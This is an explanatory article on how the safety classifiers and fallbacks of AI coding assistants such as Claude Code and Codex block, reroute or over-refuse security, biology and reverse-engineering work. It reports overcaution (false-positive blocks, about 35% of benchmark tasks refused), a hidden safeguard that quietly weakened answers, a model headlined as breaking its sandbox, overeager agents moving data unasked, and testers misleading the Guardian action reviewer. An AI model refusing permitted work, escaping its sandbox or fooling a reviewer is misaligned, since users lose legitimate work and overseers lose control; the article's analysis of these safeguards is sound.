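Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026) presented a model close to Fable 5 in general ability but behind Mythos 5 in cybersecurity. Its safeguards had the same targets as Fable 5's, except that everyone could use it to look for vulnerabilities in source code. According to the system card, as quoted by thezvi, this was allowed because finding bugs is a core part of developing secure software. The safeguards still blocked searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs. Attackers often have only the compiled version of a program, while its developers have the source, and the classifier can observe which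 of the two a request involves. This makes the rule much easier to apply than one based on which flaws other models could find.

Fable 5.1 adopted the same rule in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* told Claude Code users to expect the cyber safeguards to intervene about 60% less often per session than with Fable 5. The announcement also describes this as 60% fewer false positives, and attributes part of the reduction to the new permission to look for vulnerabilities. That part came from changing the rules rather than from recognising harmless requests more accurately. Some of the rest may have only reversed July's increase, because the announcement compares Fable 5.1 with Fable 5's "previous safeguards" without specifying which version.

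What gets blocked can change even when the policy stays the same. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the model's cyber safeguards enforce the same policy as those on Opus 5, but Anthropic temporarily widened the margin because the new model was more capable. A developer who upgraded from Opus 5 could therefore start seeing blocks on a project that had previously run into none, even though Anthropic still considered the work permitted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) mentions only that the model comes with the safeguards developed for the company's most capable models.

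A week later, the stronger safeguards reached a cheaper range of models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits it reserved*, calls Sonnet 5.5 the first Sonnet to ship with them. Sonnet 5 already had some cyber safeguards, since Anthropic included them in its comparison with Fable 5.1. They blocked defensive coding less often but also missed some of the searches for flaws in compiled programs that Anthropic wanted to stop, as one would expect from a more lenient setting.

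In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two versions of one model, and Fable again had the stricter safeguards. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that early testing in Anthropic's chat service, Claude Code and Cowork found about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. Cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those two categories made up nearly all the blocks, roughly three-quarters of the blocks on Fable 5.1 were for cyber.

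The two 60% cuts suggest that a Fable user in November ran into far fewer cyber blocks than one in the summer. They can't be combined into a single drop to 16% of the original number, because one counts interventions per Claude Code session and the other counts blocks across three products. Anthropic still advises people who do routine security work on Fable models to expect high fallback rates.

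### The biology classifier as a test of retuning

The largest documented reduction in fallbacks was in biology. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it feared the model could help someone develop a biological weapon. In August it replaced the classifier but kept the model, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

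Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, the set of rules that defines what it should block, to describe permitted uses in much more detail. Outside experts and company staff commented on the changes. Anthropic then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful material. Afterward, questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology were much more likely to go through, while questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still led to a fallback.

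This is good evidence that many of the earlier blocks came from the classifier's rules and not from anything unavoidable in the model. The same approach could help with code. If a rule only prohibits debugging malware, the classifier has to infer what malware looks like. Detailed examples of harmless inventories, remote administration tools and obfuscated commercial software would teach it which similarities to ignore.

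An improvement as large as the one in biology may be harder to achieve in cybersecurity. The first biology classifier blocked both a school question about natural selection and research on a dangerous virus, which are easy to tell apart. But harmless and malicious programs can contain exactly the same code, so better rules can't resolve every case. Once Anthropic has removed the obvious mistakes, reducing false positives further may mean missing more attacks.

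The 85% figure doesn't show whether the biology update caused the classifier to miss more attacks. Anthropic gives no rate of missed attacks before and after, and "generally" catching harmful content could mean catching 99% of it or considerably less. It is also unclear which requests the reduction covers. In August the company applied the figure to all biology-related fallbacks, but in September it described the same improvement as 85% fewer interventions on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine.

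The same gap affects the cyber figures. Fable 5.1's classifiers caught essentially every harmful example in Anthropic's coverage test, but a test with scores that high can't reveal a small loss of protection in the next version. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as before. A convincing comparison would run the old and new classifiers on the same fresh attacks and the same ordinary coding sessions, then report how many attacks each missed and how many harmless requests each blocked.

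## What happens after Claude Code flags a request

When a classifier flags a request on one of the newer Claude models, Claude Code usually passes the work to an older, weaker model, so the developer still gets an answer. The text that triggered the classifier stays in the conversation.

### From the flag to the fallback

Suppose the developer of the office inventory asks Fable 5.1 for the `last_seen` field. The first request goes through, but the second includes the file's contents. The cyber classifier wrongly flags the list of machines and their last report times as part of a botnet controller and blocks the request, so Fable 5.1 never makes the edit.

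Claude Code then sends the same request to Opus 4.8, which will normally make the edit, and shows a notice in the transcript. In June 2026, according to a Reddit post reproduced in OffSeq's *Fable 5 is unusable at this point*, the notice said that the model's safety measures had "flagged something in this session", which "sometimes happens with safe, normal conversations". It didn't identify the flagged text or the type of harm, so developers could tell that a classifier had flagged the session but not why. The poster was researching software security and complained that every question ended up going to Opus 4.8.

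When Claude Code flags a request to any Fable or Opus 5 model for cybersecurity, Opus 4.8 takes over. According to Anthropic, the replacement can be different for biology flags, and some models have no replacement.

| Model that the classifier blocked | After a cyber flag | After a biology flag |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No replacement |
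| Sonnet 5.5 | Sonnet 5 | No replacement |

The session then stays on the replacement, Opus 4.8, even for unrelated requests, until the developer switches back with the `/model` command. If a model is overloaded, however, a backup model that the developer has set up for that purpose takes over only for the current turn, and Claude Code tries the original model first for the next message. The difference makes sense because an overloaded server may recover within minutes, while the flagged text will still be in the conversation.

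The effort setting also carries over. Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort and Opus 4.8 to high, so after a fallback from Opus 5.5, the older Opus 4.8 normally runs at medium and reasons less than it usually would.

Opus 4.8 has its own safety systems, which can block the request a second time. If that happens, Claude Code has no other model to try, so the developer has to edit the message or start a new session. Anthropic hasn't published how often second blocks happen, but they are probably uncommon for ordinary code because Opus 4.8 has a smaller safety margin than the Fable models. People doing legitimate security work can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.

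Developers can also set Claude Code to require confirmation before it switches models. It then pauses at a flagged request and lets the developer change models or edit the prompt. It can't pause inside a subagent, so the subagent fails and returns an error to the main model, which has to deal with the unfinished work. With automatic switching, only the subagent moves to the weaker model, and the main session keeps its model. Anthropic describes the transcript notice as appearing in the main conversation, so a developer may not realise that a subagent used Opus 4.8 for part of a large job.

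Sometimes no switch is possible. If an employer's list of permitted models excludes Opus 4.8, for example, the request simply ends with the block.

### Fallback through the API

Developers who build their own software on Claude's API get no fallback unless they set it up. Otherwise, their software has to recognise the stop reason "refusal" and try another model itself. UK AISI's model-testing software, for instance, lets researchers name up to three fallback models. If they name none, it reports the block with its own stop reason, "content_filter".

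The API can also retry the request automatically if the developer adds a setting to it, using either the model Anthropic recommends for that category or models the developer has chosen. Every request needs the setting. Bricken and colleagues warn that features such as retry buttons often build their own requests and can omit it without anyone noticing. If the fallback model is overloaded or the customer has reached its rate limit, the request stays blocked.

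For about an hour after a switch, the API sends requests in that conversation straight to the model that answered. This avoids a predictable block on every turn. After that, the API may try the original model again, and the classifier will probably block the request if the flagged text is still in the conversation.

Fallback also complicates benchmark scores. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis counted fallback answers towards Fable 5's results. Vals AI, another tester, published one set of scores that included them and another that counted every block as a failure. On Agents' Last Exam, evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. The published pass rates imply only about 15%, but that estimate is less direct and assumes the overall pass rate was a simple weighted average, which it probably wasn't.

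### Why the next message can fail too

If the developer switches back to Fable 5.1 after the edit and types "thanks, now run the tests", the classifier will probably flag the request again. The new message is harmless, but the request still includes the `Host` file. Anthropic warns that new messages in the same session are usually blocked too. Closing and reopening the session doesn't help, because Claude Code reloads the saved conversation. For software that uses the API, Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase the turn that caused the block, or clear the history, before they continue.

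Starting a new conversation helps if the flagged text came from a single message or from a file the model no longer needs, but not if Claude Code sends the text at the start of every session. For example, if the inventory's CLAUDE.md includes the phrase "agents on each host report to the control server" and the developer has just changed `remote_exec.py`, the first request of each new session will contain both that phrase and the file's name, which is listed in the version control status. The classifier could then flag the session even if the developer typed only a greeting.

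Mike Famulare, a disease-modelling researcher, reported a similar problem in June 2026. According to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of essentially every session, including one where the only input was "hello!" and the model had read no files. The headline is misleading because the 5% figure covers fallbacks of every kind. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, took the report as evidence that a flag can be triggered by wording in the system prompt or by the names of MCP servers, which connect Claude Code to outside tools and data. Given Famulare's field, the biology classifier was probably responsible, but the cyber classifier can misfire in the same way.

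Claude Code's safe mode can help find the cause of a flag. It starts a session without CLAUDE.md, MCP servers and other customisations, but still sends the version control status and directory names. If the same prompt now goes through, one of the customisations probably contributed to the flag. If it doesn't, the remaining possible causes include the prompt itself and the names of files and directories.

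### A website scanner that switched every time

*Choosing Claude Models for Enterprise Security and Compliance Workloads*, by the cloud consultancy CloudThat, describes a longer search for what triggered a flag. CloudThat's tool Site Lens inspects public websites for weaknesses, such as poor encryption settings or badly protected cookies. The company says these inspections are authorised and strictly read-only. Site Lens ran Fable 5 in Claude Code through Amazon's Bedrock service, and every scan switched to Opus 4.8 soon after it started.

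The on-screen warning looked like a problem with model availability, which could have led the team to check permissions and server regions. The session transcript listed the category as "cyber", which pointed to the classifier. The team also found a configuration mistake in how Site Lens identified its models, but correcting it didn't stop the switches.

The team then made about 40 test calls with the full prompt, individual sections and reworded versions. It found no single part it could remove to solve the problem, and concluded that the classifier was reacting to the security assessment as a whole. The team set Site Lens to use Opus 4.8 from the start. The scans still covered everything, and each avoided a delay of about five seconds.

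The lack of a single trigger has two possible explanations. Each section of the prompt might look only slightly suspicious, with the total exceeding the classifier's threshold. Or several sections might each be enough to cause a block, so that removing any one makes no difference. If tested alone, every section should pass in the first case, and several should fail in the second. CloudThat doesn't give results for individual sections, so its conclusion is plausible but not the only one that fits.

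The classifier may not have made a mistake, either. Scanning public systems is a low-risk dual-use activity, and Fable 5's classifiers deliberately block many such activities, whether or not the system's owner has given permission.

The case is good evidence that legitimate security work can trigger a fallback every time, and that rewording the prompt may not help. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary programming, because Site Lens is designed to look for weaknesses. CloudThat says Opus 4.8 preserved the quality of the audits, but this is hard to assess because Fable 5 never finished one for comparison.

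### Who pays for a blocked request

When Fable 5 came out in June, Anthropic didn't charge for any request that a classifier blocked before the answer began. By September it was charging for these blocks in three categories, but not in the cyber category.

| Stage | Cyber | Biology, AI development and reasoning extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Block before any output | No charge | Normal charge |
| Block during the answer | Charge for the input and the output so far | Same |
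| Answer from a fallback model | Separate charge at that model's rates | Same, where a fallback exists |

Even a free block counts towards an API customer's rate limits.

Switching models would also be expensive without a refund. Anthropic keeps a processed copy of a long conversation, called a cache, that the model can reuse cheaply, but each model needs its own. At launch, according to Bricken and colleagues, creating a cache cost at least 1.25 times the normal input price, while reading from one cost a tenth of that price. The refund reduced the cost of moving a 100,000-token conversation to Opus 4.8 from the price of at least 125,000 ordinary input tokens to the price of 10,000. Claude Code users get the refund automatically, but, as Anthropic's *Fallback credit* explains, API developers who write their own retry have to claim it within five minutes.

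Anthropic says it charges for early blocks to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, but it doesn't charge for cyber blocks. Attackers have good reason to probe the cyber classifier too, so Anthropic presumably believes that too much of the cost would fall on people doing harmless work.

This doesn't show how often the cyber classifier is wrong. In its help pages, Anthropic explains which categories it charges for by citing the lowest false positive *rates*, but in its API documentation it cites low *volumes* of false positives. Claude Code users probably send far more requests that resemble hacking than dangerous biology, so the cyber classifier could make more mistakes in total than the biology classifier even with the same error rate.

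The categories Anthropic charges for can also change. Anthropic replaced Fable 5's biology classifier in August and was charging for early biology blocks by September. If it starts charging for early cyber blocks, that will suggest it thinks the cyber classifier has improved too.

### The hidden safeguard of June 2026

The switch to Opus 4.8 is separate from the hidden safeguard that weakened answers about AI development, though some accounts confuse the two. Anthropic agreed to make that safeguard visible within two days of releasing Fable 5. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) traced the dispute to a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card. The safeguard covered work such as building the infrastructure to train large models, and Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called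 it "secret sabotage", and even AI safety experts who usually side with the company objected.

The hidden safeguard did not cover cybersecurity. Bricken and colleagues had announced the fallback for cyber and biology requests on the day of the release, and Goldman reports that those switches came with a visible notification. When Anthropic made the hidden safeguard visible, its developers described the new arrangement as "the same as our safeguards for cyber and bio" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*).

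Some of Fable 5's safeguards rerouted requests and displayed a notice, while a hidden one weakened Fable 5's own answers without rerouting the request. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* mixed up the two kinds when it reported that Fable 5 would "quietly reroute requests to a lesser model".

Hyrax similarly warned companies about sessions "silently served by Opus 4.8". This can happen in software built on the API, but for a different reason. The API's response names the model that answered, but the software may not show that name to its users.

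The hidden safeguard neither blocked requests nor concerned malware, so it was not the reason Fable 5 blocked a developer's harmless code as possible malware. Anthropic acknowledged the visible false positives during the dispute. In the thread behind *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, its developer account, ClaudeDevs, promised to tune the cyber and biology classifiers to "trigger less often on harmless requests". July's stricter cyber classifier instead triggered on harmless requests more often.

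## Blocks, false alarms and account bans in OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI added a fallback to its own coding assistant four months before Fable 5 came out. When it released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, it began sending flagged requests to an older model, GPT-5.2. Codex users have since reported many of the same false positives as Claude Code users. Some also report that OpenAI banned them after they used Codex to take apart their own devices.

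### OpenAI's layers

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for deciding which safeguards a model needs. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks but was adding safeguards as a precaution.

According to *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI's documentation page for Codex users, the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials. Classifiers also look for signs of suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2. The page mentions no other response to high-risk traffic, but Codex sometimes withholds the answer altogether. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on a personal blog about Codex, describes hidden responses and a warning that the account has been "flagged for potentially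 high-risk cyber activity". The titles of several bug reports also describe hidden answers, as well as interrupted sessions.

Codex also limits what the model can do on the developer's computer. The model normally works in a sandbox, where it can edit the project's files and run local commands but can't use the internet. Any action outside those limits needs approval from the user or, since April 2026, from a second model. This second model is called Auto-review in OpenAI's documentation and Guardian in the program's code.

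The last layer applies to the whole account. Vaughan (2026) writes in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* that after repeated flags, OpenAI can reroute everything an account sends until the user verifies their identity or the restriction lapses. OpenAI can also ban the account.

If the developer of the office inventory uses Codex to add `last_seen` to the `Host` record, a classifier could reroute the request as soon as the model has read the file. Guardian would not be involved in the edit, because the file is inside the sandbox. It would be involved only when the developer asks Codex to push the change to the company's repository, which requires internet access.

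### Rerouted to GPT-5.2

At first, OpenAI rerouted whole accounts. A developer whose work set off the classifiers could lose access to GPT-5.3-Codex for all their projects, including those unrelated to security. To regain access, developers could verify their identity through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI recognised that this wouldn't suit everyone and planned to check individual requests instead "in most cases".

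Many of these developers may not have known they were using a weaker model. When OpenAI wrote the page, only the latest test version of the Codex command-line program showed a notice about rerouting. The company promised to add the notice to its other programs within days. Until then, users had to look up the model's name in the request logs.

OpenAI expected the safeguards to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gave no figure. Even an exact percentage would be a poor measure of how many developers lost access, because under account-level checks one mistaken flag could reroute all of a busy developer's requests. When it announced the access programme, OpenAI warned that people doing security work might be affected while it calibrated the classifiers.

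A bug may have caused some of the early flags. In a Hacker News thread started that February, the commenter connorshinn wrote that a bug had mistakenly flagged some users for cyber abuse, that OpenAI appeared to have fixed it, and that most people didn't need to do anything. The commenter wasn't speaking for OpenAI and didn't say how many users were affected.

False positives continued after that. Vaughan's July post lists reports from people administering systems, working on internal documentation and maintaining their own repositories. The post dates these reports to between April and July, but one of them, issue 12171, is probably older. The Codex tracker grew by about 170 entries a day between 19 May and 11 July, and at that rate issue 12171 dates from mid-March. If the tracker grew more slowly before May, the report would be older still, within weeks of GPT-5.3-Codex's release.

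By July, according to Vaughan, Codex was rerouting flagged requests from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-5.2, the same fallback model as in February, so the downgrade was much larger than before.

Vaughan thinks the classifier reacts to combinations of words such as "token", "payload" and "authorization" rather than to the developer's intent. These words are common in ordinary web software. If Vaughan is right, a developer repairing a security check in their own program would look about as suspicious as one bypassing the check in someone else's.

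Suspicious words in prompts could be part of the explanation, but the evidence is thin. People whose work Codex has flagged naturally search their prompts for such words, which are common enough to turn up whether or not they caused the flag. Repeatedly sending the same request with only the suspicious word changed would test this, but nobody seems to have published such a test for Codex. In Campbell and colleagues' study of other models, attack vocabulary and claims of authorisation predicted refusals only slightly better than guessing.

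### The Guardian regression of July 2026

Guardian normally approves nearly everything it reviews. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from the company's own use of Codex. The sandbox already permitted 9,280 of them. Guardian reviewed the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

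In a separate test on actions that OpenAI's staff had approved, Guardian approved 99.1%. The remaining 0.9% is the closest thing to a published false positive rate for any part of Codex. It may overstate Guardian's mistakes, because people sometimes approve risky commands without reading them properly, which is one of the reasons OpenAI built it. But the test used OpenAI's own traffic from March, and other companies' projects could produce more false alarms.

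OpenAI released version 0.144.0 of the Codex command-line program on 9 July (Tech Dev Notes, *Codex CLI 0.144.0*, 2026). According to Vaughan, the release gave Guardian new instructions intended to improve its detection of dangerous actions. Vaughan reports that Guardian instead began to treat ordinary pushes to private repositories as data theft, the publishing of software packages as an attack on the software supply chain, and scripts that routinely replace passwords and keys as attempts to steal them.

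OpenAI reversed the change on 13 July, within four days of making it. In the release note for version 0.144.2, which Vaughan quotes, the company said it had restored Guardian's earlier policy, request format and tool behaviour "after rolling back a prompting regression".

The detail about private repositories is less certain. The release note doesn't mention it, and Vaughan cites the notes for version 0.144.0, where OpenAI is unlikely to have described a fault it hadn't yet discovered. None of the bug reports Vaughan cites mentions a blocked push in its title. One dates from 11 July, in the middle of the four days, but it is about hidden answers, which suggests the classifier was responsible rather than Guardian.

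The story fits how Guardian works. A push needs the internet, so it would normally go to review, and the first item on OpenAI's *Auto-review* list of things to block is sending private data to untrusted destinations. A push to a private repository sends private code to another computer, which is harmless only because the developer trusts that computer. A small change in Guardian's instructions about which destinations to trust could make Guardian treat a routine push as a leak.

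Vaughan blames the fragility of safeguards written as prompts, and is right that no test can guarantee that a new wording is better in every case, but a test can still catch a large mistake. OpenAI had been measuring Guardian against approved actions since the spring, and replaying a few hundred ordinary pushes should have revealed the problem if Guardian was blocking most of them. OpenAI hasn't explained why its tests didn't prevent this. Perhaps the test traffic contained too few pushes, or the fault lay in the request format or the tools, which OpenAI also restored.

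The classifier continued to produce false positives after the rollback. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) lists two more reports, issues 37161 and 37854. Judging by their numbers, they were filed well after 11 July, probably in August. Developers who updated Codex to get rid of cyber warnings may therefore have fixed something other than the cause.

### Why a blocked action is different from a refusal

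When Guardian wrongly denies a push, the developer still has the finished code saved on their computer, unlike when a model refuses to write it. The tests may already have passed, and a developer who is at the keyboard can usually push the code by hand in a few seconds.

The cause is also easier to identify, because Guardian returns its reason to the main model. It also returns an instruction not to reach the same result by another route, so the model has to find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask. A push often has no such alternative, because its purpose is to get the code onto the other computer.

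Users can overrule a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action. Guardian reviews the retry too, with the user's approval as context, and can deny it again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. If Guardian denies three actions in a row, or 10 of the last 50, Codex interrupts the model's turn.

A false alarm is much more disruptive during a long unattended job, the kind OpenAI built the reviewer for, than when the user is at their desk. Someone who leaves Codex to fix a bug overnight and push the result may find in the morning that it stopped at the last step.

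Missing a real leak can be worse than raising a false alarm, because nobody can take the data back. In tests by Trębacz and colleagues, Guardian caught 99.3% of the cases in which hostile text had misled the model, but only 90.3% of those in which the model was overeager, for example by transferring data the user hadn't meant to share. An action reviewer that never held up a legitimate push would probably miss more of these overeager actions.

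OpenAI has also used Guardian to make more permissive models safer to offer. Vaughan reports that in August, Codex began requiring the sandbox and approval requests for anyone who chose one of its specialised cyber models, with Guardian reviewing the requests where available. These models discuss exploits more freely, but they need approval to use one outside the sandbox.

### Warnings and bans for reverse engineering

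In autumn 2026, a tool called Reverse Engineer Anything (REA) became popular with owners of locked or abandoned gadgets. It connects Claude Code or Codex to programs that extract a device's built-in software and decompile it, turning machine instructions back into something like readable code. *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* (Koebler, 2026), an article for the technology site 404 Media, describes people who revived devices that the manufacturer had abandoned and removed surveillance advertising from their televisions.

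Then some of them began to lose their accounts. The dates come from VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 October | A user reports that OpenAI banned their four-year-old account after they tried REA with Codex |
| 23 October | log4j, who had used Codex on Samsung televisions, reports a ban for "cyber abuse" |
| 26 October | An OpenAI engineer replies to the complaints |
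| 2 November | A developer reports a "Cyber Abuse" warning after a security review of their own code |
| 10 November | 404 Media publishes Koebler's article |

log4j put the loss at about $500, and maintained that the account had only ever done local reverse engineering and had never looked for vulnerabilities. Outsiders can't check this. OpenAI hasn't said how many accounts it restricted or whether it will restore them.

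The engineer, Tarun Gogineni, wrote that "these blocks are mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries", so some may have been intentional. He added that OpenAI doesn't prohibit reverse engineering with Codex and that "it's getting fixed". Gogineni used the word "blocks", but Koebler takes his statement to cover the account restrictions, which seems right given the complaints Gogineni was answering.

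It is unclear whether a fix followed. Three days after the statement, OpenAI released version 0.166.0 of Codex, which added clearer explanations of safety blocks and a choice of safer follow-up prompts, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026). These changes help people understand blocks but don't prevent them. The notes up to 18 November list several changes to Guardian, none described as a fix for reverse engineering. However, a fix wouldn't necessarily appear there, because OpenAI can adjust its classifiers and account checks without updating the program. The warning of 2 November suggests that the wider problem continued for at least a week after Gogineni's message.

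Koebler's less charitable explanation is that big AI companies are protecting the hardware manufacturers whose restrictions people were removing. The article offers no evidence that any manufacturer asked for this. It also mentions that Decomp.wtf, a project for decompiling games, had just shut down, but the project's author blamed objections from others in the decompilation community. Matt Brown, a security researcher who has run into such blocks, thinks AI companies set their filters strictly because they are under pressure not to help criminals.

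Brown's explanation fits the work better. To replace the software on a locked television, the owner may have to find and exploit a weakness in its protection. An attacker trying to take over televisions would start the same way, and the only difference is who owns the device.

OpenAI may also have tightened its safeguards shortly before the complaints. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a forthcoming model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance, and that it needed stronger safeguards. But the users didn't say in their reports which model they were using. REA's popularity could have caused the complaints without any change at OpenAI, because far more people were decompiling programs.

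Repeated flags make honest hobbyists look worse than they should. If a classifier wrongly flagged one session in 100 and its mistakes were independent, the chance of it wrongly flagging three sessions in a row would be one in a million, and a company might reasonably treat three flags as proof of bad intent. But someone who spends three evenings working on the same television sends nearly the same material each time. If the first session is flagged, the other two probably will be as well, so the chance of three flags is closer to one in 100. OpenAI hasn't published its rule for turning flags into bans, but any rule that counts flags has to allow for similar sessions being flagged for the same reason.

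### Codex compared with Claude Code

Claude users ran into trouble with REA too. Koebler quotes a Discord user's complaint that "Claude is refusing to decompile anything". Brown told 404 Media that every block they had seen on reverse engineering matched the "cyber" category, which suggests a classifier, though the model itself could also have refused. In *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus*, Cornelißen (2026) found no official ban on reverse engineering at either company, only classifiers that react to the analysis of compiled programs.

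| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Work that can trigger a flag | Security work, especially exploits and the search for flaws in compiled programs | Security work, and by users' accounts reverse engineering and routine administration |
| Usual result | Opus 4.8 takes over | GPT-5.2 takes over, or Codex hides the answer |
| Duration | The rest of the session, unless the user switches back | One request, or everything the account sends |
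| What the user sees | A notice that safeguards flagged the session | A notice of the rerouting, or a warning about the account |
| Bans reported after reverse engineering | None by 10 November | Several |

The two companies' triggers are similar, but the consequences for users can be very different. With Anthropic's fallback, the hobbyist keeps the account and can use an older model that may still do the work. A ban from OpenAI stops all work in Codex, and people who sign in with a ChatGPT account may lose ChatGPT as well. Anthropic can also suspend accounts, so the lack of reported Anthropic bans may reflect how few cases the press has covered rather than a gentler policy. ChatGPT users have separately reported sudden deactivations since early November, which makes it harder to tell which of the later bans were related to hacking.

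Codex's action reviewer, Guardian, receives the results of earlier commands and can occasionally look things up for itself, whereas Claude Code withholds those results from its reviewer. Guardian therefore has a better chance of establishing that a repository is private and belongs to the developer's company. This access also exposes it to more hostile text, and Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled Guardian into approving commands.

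Both companies offer professionals wider access after a check. OpenAI does this through a programme called Daybreak, which its *GPT‑6 Cyber* invites security teams to join. Brown is instead buying hardware to run models at home, because the big companies' rules "will randomly change without warning on the same model". Brown has already used GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, to find hidden Bluetooth commands in a propane tank's gas monitor. Running models at home takes a powerful computer and some skill, which many people who only want to remove advertisements from their television don't have.

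## Verified access and the cost to defenders

A classifier can't determine from the `Host` file whether the developer owns the computers it describes. Anthropic and OpenAI deal with this mainly by verifying users' identities and then relaxing the cyber safeguards on their accounts. One researcher passed the check in an afternoon. Others failed it, or passed and noticed no difference, and some defenders were blocked when they had no time to apply for verification.

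### What the vendors ask for

Anthropic opened its Cyber Verification Program in April 2026, around the time it released Opus 4.7. The programme had one access level until 6 October, when Anthropic split it into three levels. OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak and has two levels, Blue and Red.

| Access | Who may apply | Intended work | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
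| Anthropic, Defense | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches | None given |
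| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | None given |

According to Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program*, nobody needs approval for everyday secure development, such as reviewing code or patching known issues. Individuals who need approval for other work must have a paid plan and a government-issued photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must give their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, they also need evidence of their work, such as testers' professional certificates or public credit for finding a flaw. Anthropic and the US government review applications for Specialized Access together.

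OpenAI also requires individuals to verify their identity and have a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that confirms a login. The required account settings turn off passwords and ordinary email recovery, so someone who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account permanently.

The two programmes cover different models. Anthropic's tiers apply to Mythos from version 5.1 and to Opus and Sonnet from version 5.5. They don't cover Fable, so an approved developer presumably has to switch to Mythos, the less restricted version of the same model, to benefit. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on any version of Astra or on the newer GPT-6.1 Sol and 6.2 Sol. All of these require Daybreak Red, which isn't open to individual applicants. An independent researcher can therefore get reduced safeguards on Anthropic's strongest public models but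 not on OpenAI's.

Some work stays off limits at every level of access. Anthropic's current list, from October, includes mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, extortion and any request with a stated malicious intent. *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic's approval email of 2 September, excluded whole techniques, including ransomware development and servers for controlling hijacked machines. The October list mostly describes harms and purposes instead. That should suit professional testers who imitate criminals' methods, but it relies more on Anthropic having approved the right people.

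Anthropic's approval also covers only an organisation's own systems by default. Security work for customers needs a second application. CloudThat's website scanner would face a further obstacle because it ran through Amazon's Bedrock service, and for now Anthropic admits Bedrock customers only if they have an exemption from its data retention rules.

### Retained data and exposed keys

Someone who passes an identity check could still attack a system they don't have permission to test, so Anthropic also monitors what approved users do and normally requires them to let it keep their data.

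This was a problem for companies with zero data retention, which means the vendor doesn't store their requests and answers. In April, Anthropic's application form, *Cyber Use Case*, listed them as ineligible. By July, Anthropic was letting them enrol through a separate workspace with retention switched on. Since October, organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos have been able to keep it for internal work. OpenAI handles retention separately from Daybreak, and approval doesn't include zero retention.

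Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*, points out that the retained material may describe weaknesses in a company's own product. This worry is reasonable because a security review could show an attacker where to start, and some companies have promised their customers not to let third parties keep such information.

Verification also loses its value if someone else gets hold of the account. On 17 October, OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, announced that attackers had broken into an older system. The breach affected 1.4% of users of its online platform, OpenCode Console. Some users stored API keys there, which software uses like passwords to access paid AI services. *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the exposed keys may have included some for all three companies' models.

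Bot Mutiny's *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users* (2026) describes developers finding charges they hadn't authorised. OpenCode connected the breach to "a large-scale distillation attack", in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk to train another model. Sceptics thought this connection was unproven. In the statements Bot Mutiny quotes, OpenCode doesn't mention a safeguard obstructing its response, so the incident isn't evidence that safeguards hinder defenders.

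If an approved organisation had left a key in OpenCode Console, whoever took it might have got the relaxed safeguards too. That risk helps explain some of the requirements for verified access. Anthropic requires organisations with Defense Access to replace their keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December it will stop accepting long-lived keys at that level.

### Approved but still blocked

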